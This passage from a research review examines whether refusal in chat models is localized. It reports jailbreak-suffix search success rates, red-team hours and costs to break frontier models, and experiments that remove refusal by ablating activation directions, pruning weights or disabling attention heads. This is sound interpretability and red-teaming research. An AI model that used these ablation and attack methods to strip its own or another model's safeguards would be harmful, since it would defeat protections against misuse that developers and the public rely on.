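Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in an activation, $p$ is the number of bits used to store each dimension, and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The value of $\chi$ stayed between about 16 and 25 for models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It is the easiest of these measures of size to compare between models, but it may not be much use for studying refusal. If it is nearly constant, it can't distinguish a model with narrow refusal from one with broad refusal, and the experiments did not involve refusal. The suffix push is more promising because it measures movement along an axis related to refusal, as long as researchers use the same rule to choose the layer and the sets of requests in each model.

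### Ease of finding an attack

For open models, a researcher can run many searches and report the share that reach a chosen universality score. If 2% do, finding one such suffix takes 50 searches on average, and multiplying by the computing time per search gives the average total time. However, this total depends on the search method as much as on the model. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started some searches from a handwritten jailbreak instead of a neutral string and kept the ordinary objective, most of the gains in universality were similar to those from the altered objective.

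The method that needs the least compute can also vary between models. Optimizing one suffix on ten requests takes as much compute as ten separate searches. On Gemma 2 2B, this was justified because no suffix optimized on a single request worked as well as the ten-request suffix. On Llama 3.1, more than a third of the single-request suffixes worked better.

GCG needs a model's gradients, so for closed models researchers instead count the attempts or money an attack takes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports put this at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. They probably aren't independent, since if one attack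 fails on a request, the next may well fail too.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, but it uses the term more loosely than suffix researchers would. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies, the head of its red team (people who attack a system to test it), describes a recipe for consistently extracting harmful, accurate information over many interactions. An attacker may adapt this recipe to each request, so it need not be a fixed string. Expert hours therefore measure how long it takes to find a broader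 kind of attack than the kind universality scores measure.

In the best-known comparison, the institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, looking in each for a jailbreak that worked on requests for help with biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes in the first system, because a publicly known technique worked. It took more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The time also depends heavily on the subject of the requests. Davies gives five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

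More recent figures are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

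The developers report their own results in measures that can't be converted into hours. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

The time an expert team takes to find a universal attack is also a single observation, because the team stops once it finds one that works. Another team, or the same team with better luck, might take half as long. Skill and tools improve between tests, so later systems look easier to break than they would have with the earlier team's skill and tools.

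### Model or system

The number of hours experts need to find an attack is the least useful measure for studying localization because it usually reflects a whole system, not just the model. Developers add classifiers to a chat model, which are AI systems that read the conversation and block dangerous material. An attacker has to get the model to comply and also avoid detection by the classifiers. If a jailbreak took seven hours, the attacker might have spent ten minutes getting past the model's own refusal and the rest getting past a classifier. The seven-hour total would then show almost nothing about the model's internals.

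Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If an attack takes longer to find on Fable 5.1, the difference can't come from how refusal is built into their shared weights.

The differences between subjects have a similar explanation. The UK AI Security Institute points out that some monitoring models cover only one category of request. Biological requests may therefore take hours to unlock because a classifier guards them, rather than because the model refuses them through a broader mechanism. The institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). It thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them.

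Evaluators can test the layers separately. OpenAI let the institute switch off selected safeguards during testing so that it could probe individual parts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, distinguishes refusals by the API (the interface that developers' software uses) from refusals by the model. But the boundary between the layers is not always sharp. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's activations, so part of the outer defense depends on the model's internal state.

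The cleanest evidence about localization comes from attacks that change only the input to a model running without classifiers, which is how Ben-Tov and colleagues worked. Anyone can run an open model this way. Davies reports that open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, but this ratio doesn't isolate the contribution of classifiers, because an attacker with access to the weights can also remove refusal directly.

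### Failed searches

A failed search is only weak evidence that a model has no universal attacks, because a better search might find some. With the ordinary objective, suffixes for Llama 3.1 averaged 2.1%, less than a fifth of Gemma's average. The altered objective used the same amount of computing and raised Llama 3.1's average to 9.5%. Llama 3.1 was still harder to attack than Gemma, but by a factor of about two instead of five. The model had not changed, so the original gap came partly from the search and was not good evidence that Llama 3.1's refusal was much broader.

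Failed searches can put an upper bound on a search method's success rate, but only for the method that was tried. If 30 independent searches all fail, the true success rate is probably below 10% (with 95% confidence). The result would still be compatible with a 5% rate, which would yield an attack about once every 20 searches. The bound doesn't apply to searches that use a different objective, starting point or token position.

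Claude Fable 5 held in FAR.AI's test, which likewise shows only that it withstood the attacks in that test, within the test's budget. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that Fable 5 resisted most attacks but that some still worked. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests covered different harms and used different attacks.

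## Is refusal controlled by one direction or several?

Researchers with access to a model's activations can remove a suspected part of the refusal mechanism and see whether the model still refuses, instead of inferring the mechanism's structure from attacks. Most of these experiments start from the refusal direction. Removing it stops most refusals in many open chat models, but researchers have since found other directions with similar effects, and some newer models keep refusing without it.

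### Finding and removing a direction

If $\mu$ is a model's mean activation on harmful requests and $\nu$ its mean on harmless ones, both at the same layer and token position, the difference-in-means vector and its unit-length version, the refusal direction, are

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Directional ablation removes the component of an activation $x$ that lies along $\hat r$, and activation addition adds the whole vector:

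$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r, \qquad x_{\text{added}} = x + r$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with $\mu = (4, 5)$ and $\nu = (1, 1)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A harmful request with activation $(5, 5)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$ along $\hat r$. Ablation subtracts $7\hat r = (4.2, 5.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$.

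Ablation sets this component to 0 for every request. The harmless mean has a component of 1.4 before ablation, so ablation doesn't turn a harmful request into a typical harmless one. It moves both means to $(0.16, -0.12)$, so the average harmful and harmless requests become indistinguishable at this layer and position, although individual requests can still differ. Adding $r$ to the harmless mean gives $(4, 5)$, the harmful mean.

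### The single-direction experiment

Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to their 13 models, which range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters across the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer and template token, which would give 130 candidates for a model with 26 layers and five template tokens. They kept the vector that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing little else.

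They then ablated the chosen direction throughout each network and gave the models 100 new harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, while the ablated models refused far less often and produced unsafe answers. For the reverse test, they added $r$ at the layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

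Most of the models kept nearly the same scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which suggests that they didn't stop refusing simply because they were badly damaged. Scores fell consistently on one test, TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

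Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. By this they mean that the models mostly stopped refusing when they could no longer represent the direction, and that adding it made them refuse requests they would normally answer. This doesn't imply that it is the only direction with these effects, and they describe the paper as an existence proof.

Whether Llama-2-7B needed the direction to avoid giving harmful answers also depended on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions. In another test, with 159 harmful requests, removing the direction made the attack succeed 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with the model's default one, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, whose default system prompt is minimal, the rates were 74.8% without it and 79.2% with it. The wording of the prompts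 did not seem to explain the whole difference between the two model families.

### Cones of directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) looked for further directions by optimization instead of averaging. The researchers adjusted a vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but barely changed its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating the resulting directions impaired the model's other behavior less. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating an optimized direction lowered it only to 51.4. The difference-in-means vector therefore probably includes some information that refusal doesn't need.

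They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a concept cone is the set of all their combinations with nonnegative weights, apart from zero:

$$\left\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The researchers wanted every direction in the cone to control refusal, so they tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest sampled directions worked less well as cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of trying several directions leveled off at four dimensions.

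A cone doesn't necessarily mean there are several mechanisms. Suppose a model represents two signals, $u$ and $v$, along perpendicular directions and refuses when $u + v$ exceeds 4. Harmful requests have $u = v = 3$ and harmless ones have $u = v = 0$. Removing either signal from a harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model complies. Adding 5 to either signal in a harmless request makes the model refuse. Both directions are therefore "necessary" and "sufficient", and so is every direction between them. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the decision depends on a single number, $u + v$.

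Wollschläger and colleagues recognized that right angles are not enough. They found a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and ablated each in turn. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ (here a direction, not a mean) are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ examined,

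$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

where $x_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when $\mu$ has been ablated throughout the network. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the model expresses the other.

Several directions approximately satisfied this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together steadily increased the attack success rate, and ablating four was enough to exceed the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

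This is good evidence that several signals contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that they lead to separate decisions. In the toy example, the model could compute $u$ and $v$ independently and add them up at the end, and removing both would still stop more refusals than removing one. The search may also have missed some differences between mechanisms, because it optimized all the directions toward the same example replies.

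### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as requests to transcribe audio they can't hear. Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds involved harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others involved incomplete questions, unanswerable questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as human.

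The directions fall into two groups, although their typical cosine is 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and one general set of safety concerns had pairwise cosines of 0.81 to 0.92. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13 with another general safety direction. Sampling noise doesn't explain these gaps, because directions estimated from different prompts of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95. Universal attacks mostly target harmful requests, where the directions are most similar. The four similar directions have an effective number of about 1.1 in the toy model.

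Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects by adding each one to the activations and testing the models on 100 prompts they should refuse and 100 they should answer. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each set. This result alone isn't very informative, because different directions will look alike once the model refuses nearly everything.

The results at lower strengths are more convincing. The crime direction at strength 30 made Gemma refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of those it should answer. The direction for questions that treat the model as human had almost the same effect at strength 60, with rates of 100% and 66%. Different directions seem to produce roughly the same trade-off between the two rates, but at different strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both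 refusal rates near the 50% that the test set was designed to produce without steering.

The directions also changed how the models refused. With the direction for questions that treat the model as human, Gemma answered a request for help with stealing by explaining that an AI can't steal. With the crime direction, it mostly objected that the request was wrong or harmful. These styles were less distinct in Llama and Qwen.

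Ablation revealed more differences than addition did. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused about 30 to 50% of most non-safety kinds, though the rate for incomplete requests fell to 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. The test used prompts that the original Gemma had refused, so Llama and Qwen may not have refused all of them even before ablation. Safety refusals also didn't separate perfectly from other refusals, since Llama still refused 43% of one set of safety-related requests.

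### How one direction can control many refusals

Joad and colleagues analyzed the directions with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. In each of three Gemma layers, about 880 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. Adding a direction built from only the top ten features for a kind produced about the same trade-off as before, while random features had weaker and less regular effects.

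They conclude that the different refusals share a core of features, and that more specialized features affect style. Some of the overlap might come from the method, because nearly all the comparisons used the same pool of harmless prompts. But a shared core would explain why adding very different directions has similar results.

Ablating one direction can also weaken many detectors at once if their directions overlap. Suppose 11 detectors have directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5, and each request produces activation only along its own detector's direction. Ablating one detector's direction lowers the readings of the others by 25%, the square of the cosine. Ablating the average of all 11 directions lowers every reading by about 55%. If the model needs at least half the usual reading to refuse, ablating this average stops all 11 kinds of refusal, even though the model still has 11 different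 detectors. If the directions were at right angles, ablating the average would lower each reading by only 9%.

In Gemma, ablating the direction for any single kind of refusal stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a pool of all 11 kinds. The best direction estimated from a more general selection of prompts stopped 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which reviews this dispute, points out that even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, stopping refusal may not require removing several directions.

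These results also show how sensitive ablation is to the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues estimated two directions for Gemma from the same source dataset, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for each. Ablating one stopped 1.8% of refusals, and ablating the other stopped 75.8%. In Qwen, the percentage ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% across five random selections of prompts made with the same recipe. If ablating one direction fails, the model may have other mechanisms for refusal, or the researcher may have a poor estimate of the direction.

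### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate when a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore also included harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

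At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. So activations at the end of the request mostly reflected whether it was harmful, while those at the last template token mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

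The difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

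The test shows that the two directions do different things. It shows less clearly that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that sounds like a refusal. The direction might just make such words more likely. When a reader raised a similar concern about the paper's online summary, its authors replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description and that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words.

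The harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. This suggests a model might recognize harm in many ways but use a shared step to refuse. *HARC* (2026) later extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then developed a training method that links them so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal.

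### Models that need more than one direction

A shared final step could still involve several directions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) tested this on four Qwen3 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and on Qwen2.5 7B, which does not. The method trains a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

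The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information after Winninger removed one, three or five of these directions.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
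| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction was enough to overcome most refusals in the smallest model and about half in the 4B model. Qwen3 8B needed at least three to pass 50%. An ordinary difference-in-means direction did no better on the large models, succeeding 7% of the time on Qwen3 8B and 6% on Qwen3 14B. Removing up to ten random directions from either model had no effect on refusal, so the directions Winninger found were not just damaging the network. But in the 1.7B model, removing five random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%, so some of the apparent success on that model may be due to damage.

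Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. But one direction was enough for Qwen2.5 7B, which is nearly as large as Qwen3 8B, so the difference between them may come from training instead. It may also come from reasoning, because the method uses activations from the end of the prompt, and a reasoning model might decide to refuse hundreds of tokens later.

The number of directions also depends on the search method. On Qwen3 8B, five directions from Winninger's reproduction of the cone method reached 34%, compared with 73% for the new method. In the reverse test, adding the main direction made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some sentences but soon produced garbage, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. The later directions may help the model continue a refusal without being able to start one, or the method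 may have identified them poorly.

The results for Qwen3 14B are even harder to interpret. Removing five directions overcame fewer than one in five refusals and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, a drop Winninger couldn't explain. The model might use many more directions for refusal, or a curved boundary that no small set of directions captures, or the method might not work well on it.

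### Controlling a decision and computing it

Even if ablating one direction stops nearly every refusal, the model may still use several dimensions to compute refusal. The direction could be like a student's total exam mark, which alone determines whether they pass but depends on their answers to many questions. Directional ablation makes this hard to check because it acts at every layer, removing the final signal, any earlier signals that overlap with it, and whatever later layers would have computed from them.

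An intervention can also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network. Unit A varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while unit B is connected to the output but stays at zero, so neither affects the network's normal answers. The paper intervenes on the diagonal direction between A and B by swapping in its value from another input, which changes B and therefore the output. Ablating that direction can also change the output. If A is 2 and B is 0, ablation leaves A at 1 and B at −1.

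Searches for the largest effect are especially likely to find such directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which intervening on one direction in an MLP reduced a model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, while replacing the whole MLP output changed it by only 8%. It also cites a reply by Wu and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful. The concern applies more to directions that researchers optimized for their effects, as in the cone experiments, than to difference-in-means directions, which come from ordinary activations. Arditi and colleagues did, however, choose among their difference-in-means directions by effect.

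The reverse test, adding a vector, has a similar limit. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) studied five traits in two models and found that many geometrically distinct vectors changed behavior in the same way. So changing a behavior by adding a vector doesn't show that the model uses that vector to represent the behavior. The test is somewhat stronger for refusal, because Arditi and colleagues added a vector as long as the actual gap between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Their result suggests that later layers respond to a difference of about the size that real requests produce, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the earlier layers used to produce it.

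## Is refusal confined to a few layers, components or output tokens?

Directional ablation usually removes a direction at every layer and token position at once, so its success doesn't show where in the network refusal happens. To find out, researchers have interfered with single layers, attention heads and weights, and compared what safety training changes at each token of the reply. Refusal in the same model can look localized on one of these tests and spread out on another.

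### Layers

In July 2026, an independent researcher repeated the single-direction experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researcher computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of the model's 32 layers and ablated the layers one at a time. Ablating layer 12 had the largest effect.

The researcher then tested three ways of ablating the whole network on 100 new harmful requests. Removing layer 12's direction everywhere, as Arditi and colleagues would have done, succeeded on 97%. Removing each layer's own direction also succeeded on 97%, and doing so at every layer except layer 12 succeeded on 98%. So no single layer is necessary, in the sense that refusal almost disappears even when the strongest layer is left intact.

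The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers, but the result does not show redundancy in the strict sense, which requires that a layer be able to produce refusals alone. Layer 12 did not keep the model refusing when the other layers' directions were ablated. The result also does not show that the model would still refuse without layer 12. Layer 13 receives everything that layer 12 writes, so if the two layers have similar directions, ablating layer 13 removes most of layer 12's contribution.

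The experiment tested one model and scored replies by searching for refusal keywords. That method flagged 15 of 100 harmless requests as refused before any intervention, but on inspection none were. The three remaining "refusals" after ablation were also false alarms. One of these replies said that the importance of proper disposal "cannot be overstated". These errors are too small to change the comparison between the three methods.

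### Readable is not the same as causal

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) tested how early a refusal can be predicted from a model's activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, on each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. They used about 10,000 requests, half of them of a kind that models refuse. To stop the probes from relying on style, they had another model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones and vice versa.

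The probes were already about 89% accurate after the first layer in all three models tested. Accuracy passed 99% by layer 10 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, and about the middle of the 64 layers in Qwen-3.6-27B. The labels mostly reflect the type of request, not how each model responded, so the early probes may be detecting harmful subjects rather than a decision to refuse.

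Collu and colleagues caution that a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose a model copies a sign of harm into ten parts of its activations, but only one of them affects its reply. A probe could read any of the ten equally well, but erasing the nine unused copies wouldn't change the reply.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the best probes stopped fewer refusals than removing weights chosen by their effect on the model's replies.

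### Weights

To choose those weights, Wei and colleagues estimated how much the model's loss on a set of example replies would change if they set each weight to zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is low when the model gives the example reply a high probability. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

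Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. A second method removed directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights, and needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions.

The method behind the 3% figure deliberately leaves out weights that refusal shares with other abilities, so the figure is not the share of weights that refusal uses. When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring weights for refusal without this exclusion, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy also fell to about 0.35. A model has to understand a question about fraud before it can decline to answer, and it probably needs much of that understanding for every other question too. The experiment therefore shows that removing a small part of the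 model is enough to break refusal, though refusal may use a much larger part.

The location of refusal can also change. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the model on harmless examples, which is known to weaken refusal. Fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94% with no weights frozen, and still raised it to 89% with 67% of all weights frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

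### Attention heads

The most extreme claim of localization concerns a single attention head. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) changed one head in Llama-2-7B-Chat so that it attended equally to every earlier token. When they chose the most influential head for each request, the attack success rate rose from 4% to 64%, although the head contained only 0.006% of the model's parameters. Changing the same three heads for every request raised the rate to 72%.

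This result depends heavily on how the researchers disabled the heads. In a second version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues shrank the heads' outputs almost to zero and searched again for the fixed group that mattered most. Disabling up to five heads this way raised the success rate by at most 3 percentage points. When they chose the heads separately for each request, disabling four raised it by as much as 45 points. The two versions also identified almost entirely different heads.

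Zhou and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the important heads extract information about harm, which equal attention prevents. They also suggest that other parameters can make up for a silenced head. But a head with equal attention still writes an average over the preceding tokens into the residual stream, and this may disrupt later layers. In that case, corrupting one head can break refusal even though the model could refuse without that head. That would fit the finding in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that switching off any single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B made no difference.

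In another experiment, they replaced all the attention weights in the chat model with those of its base model, and the combined model remained nearly as safe as before. The heads' contribution therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining rather than safety training. This is consistent with Zong and colleagues' finding that copying MLP weights from a safety-trained model into another model transfers refusal.

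Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranking heads instead by how much their output at the last token lay along the refusal direction and removing the highest-ranked ones. Removing 50 heads, about 5% of the total, led Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests fluently. Removing around 200 made replies too short or incoherent to judge. With that many removed from Qwen-7B, 46% of replies were vague statements that the model wasn't sure what the user meant, which a careless judge might count as refusals.

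Their most important heads were in the middle and later layers, but Zhou and colleagues found theirs mainly in early layers, including one in layer 2. Both may be right, because heads that write the refusal direction probably come after heads that collect the evidence for refusing, and each ranking gives higher scores to one of these two kinds.

Huang and colleagues also showed that training can change how concentrated refusal is. They fine-tuned the models on replies to harmful requests while randomly switching off half of the attention heads, so that refusal would not depend on a small group of them. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they removed heads.

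### Models without attention

If refusal depended on attention heads, a model without attention would need some other mechanism. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied several models that don't rely solely on attention. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which updates a running summary of the text with each new token instead of looking back at earlier ones. RWKV-6 uses another kind of running update, and Zamba2 combines a state-space model with attention.

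They gave Llama-3.1-8B and each of these models the same requests, then found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. A rotation can turn a set of points but can't stretch or reshape it, so a good fit suggests that the two models arrange requests similarly. They used the rotation to map Llama's refusal direction into the other model, removed that direction, and measured how often the model gave unsafe answers. As a control, they did the same with a random direction.

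| Model and component | Unmodified | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, Llama's direction worked about as well as the model's own, which reached 41.5%. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing a random direction already caused many unsafe answers. Zamba2 offers the most useful comparison for locating refusal, because it has both attention and state-space components. Removing the direction from the state-space output had a far larger effect than removing it from the attention output. So attention isn't essential to refusal, and the components that carry it vary with the architecture, even though the direction is similar.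 The directions might be similar because the models were trained on similar text and examples of refusal.

Falcon-Mamba provides another case of information that a probe can read but that doesn't cause refusal. The model's step size controls how much each token changes its running summary. A probe on the step size gave a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. Yet when Bosco and Srinivasan held the step size constant, refusal didn't change.

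They also varied where they estimated a direction separately from where they added it. To make Falcon-Mamba resist a jailbreak, they estimated a refusal direction from a layer's output before it joins the residual stream. The jailbreak succeeded 6% of the time whether they added this direction to that output or to the residual stream. A direction estimated from the residual stream only made the text degenerate when added at the same strength, though such directions worked within a narrow range of lower strengths.

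The Llama-3.1 experiment supports the same conclusion. Applying layer 12's direction at every layer lowered a measure of the model's tendency to refuse more than applying each layer's own direction did. The best layer for estimating a direction may simply be the one with the cleanest signal, so finding that layer doesn't show where the refusal mechanism is.

### The first tokens of the reply

Refusal could involve every layer and still depend on only a few words of output. The finding of Qi and colleagues that chat models differ from their base models mainly over the first few tokens comes from a test with harmful answers written by a jailbroken model. They fed these answers to the chat and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma one token at a time. At each position $k$ they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

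$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models assign the same probability as each other to every possible token, and it grows as their predictions differ more.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a reply's first tokens control the rest, since a difference in predictions doesn't prove that they do. When they made the base version of Llama-2-7B start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time. The chat model still didn't continue harmfully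 in the other 43% of cases, so safety training had some effect beyond the opening.

The strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens, and weakly discouraged changes for later tokens, the same training raised the success rate to 4.6%.

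They trace this concentration to the training examples. People rarely write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses, so the model is rarely trained to refuse partway through a reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a reply has started with "I cannot", even a base model can predict much of what follows, so there is little left for training to correct. They prove that if the base model gives the right next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. At a probability of 98%, this limit is $0.2C$.

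In the two base models measured, later tokens had probabilities of only around 50%, which puts the limit at $C$, so the theorem guarantees little. The probabilities did rise sharply after the opening, though, as the explanation predicts.

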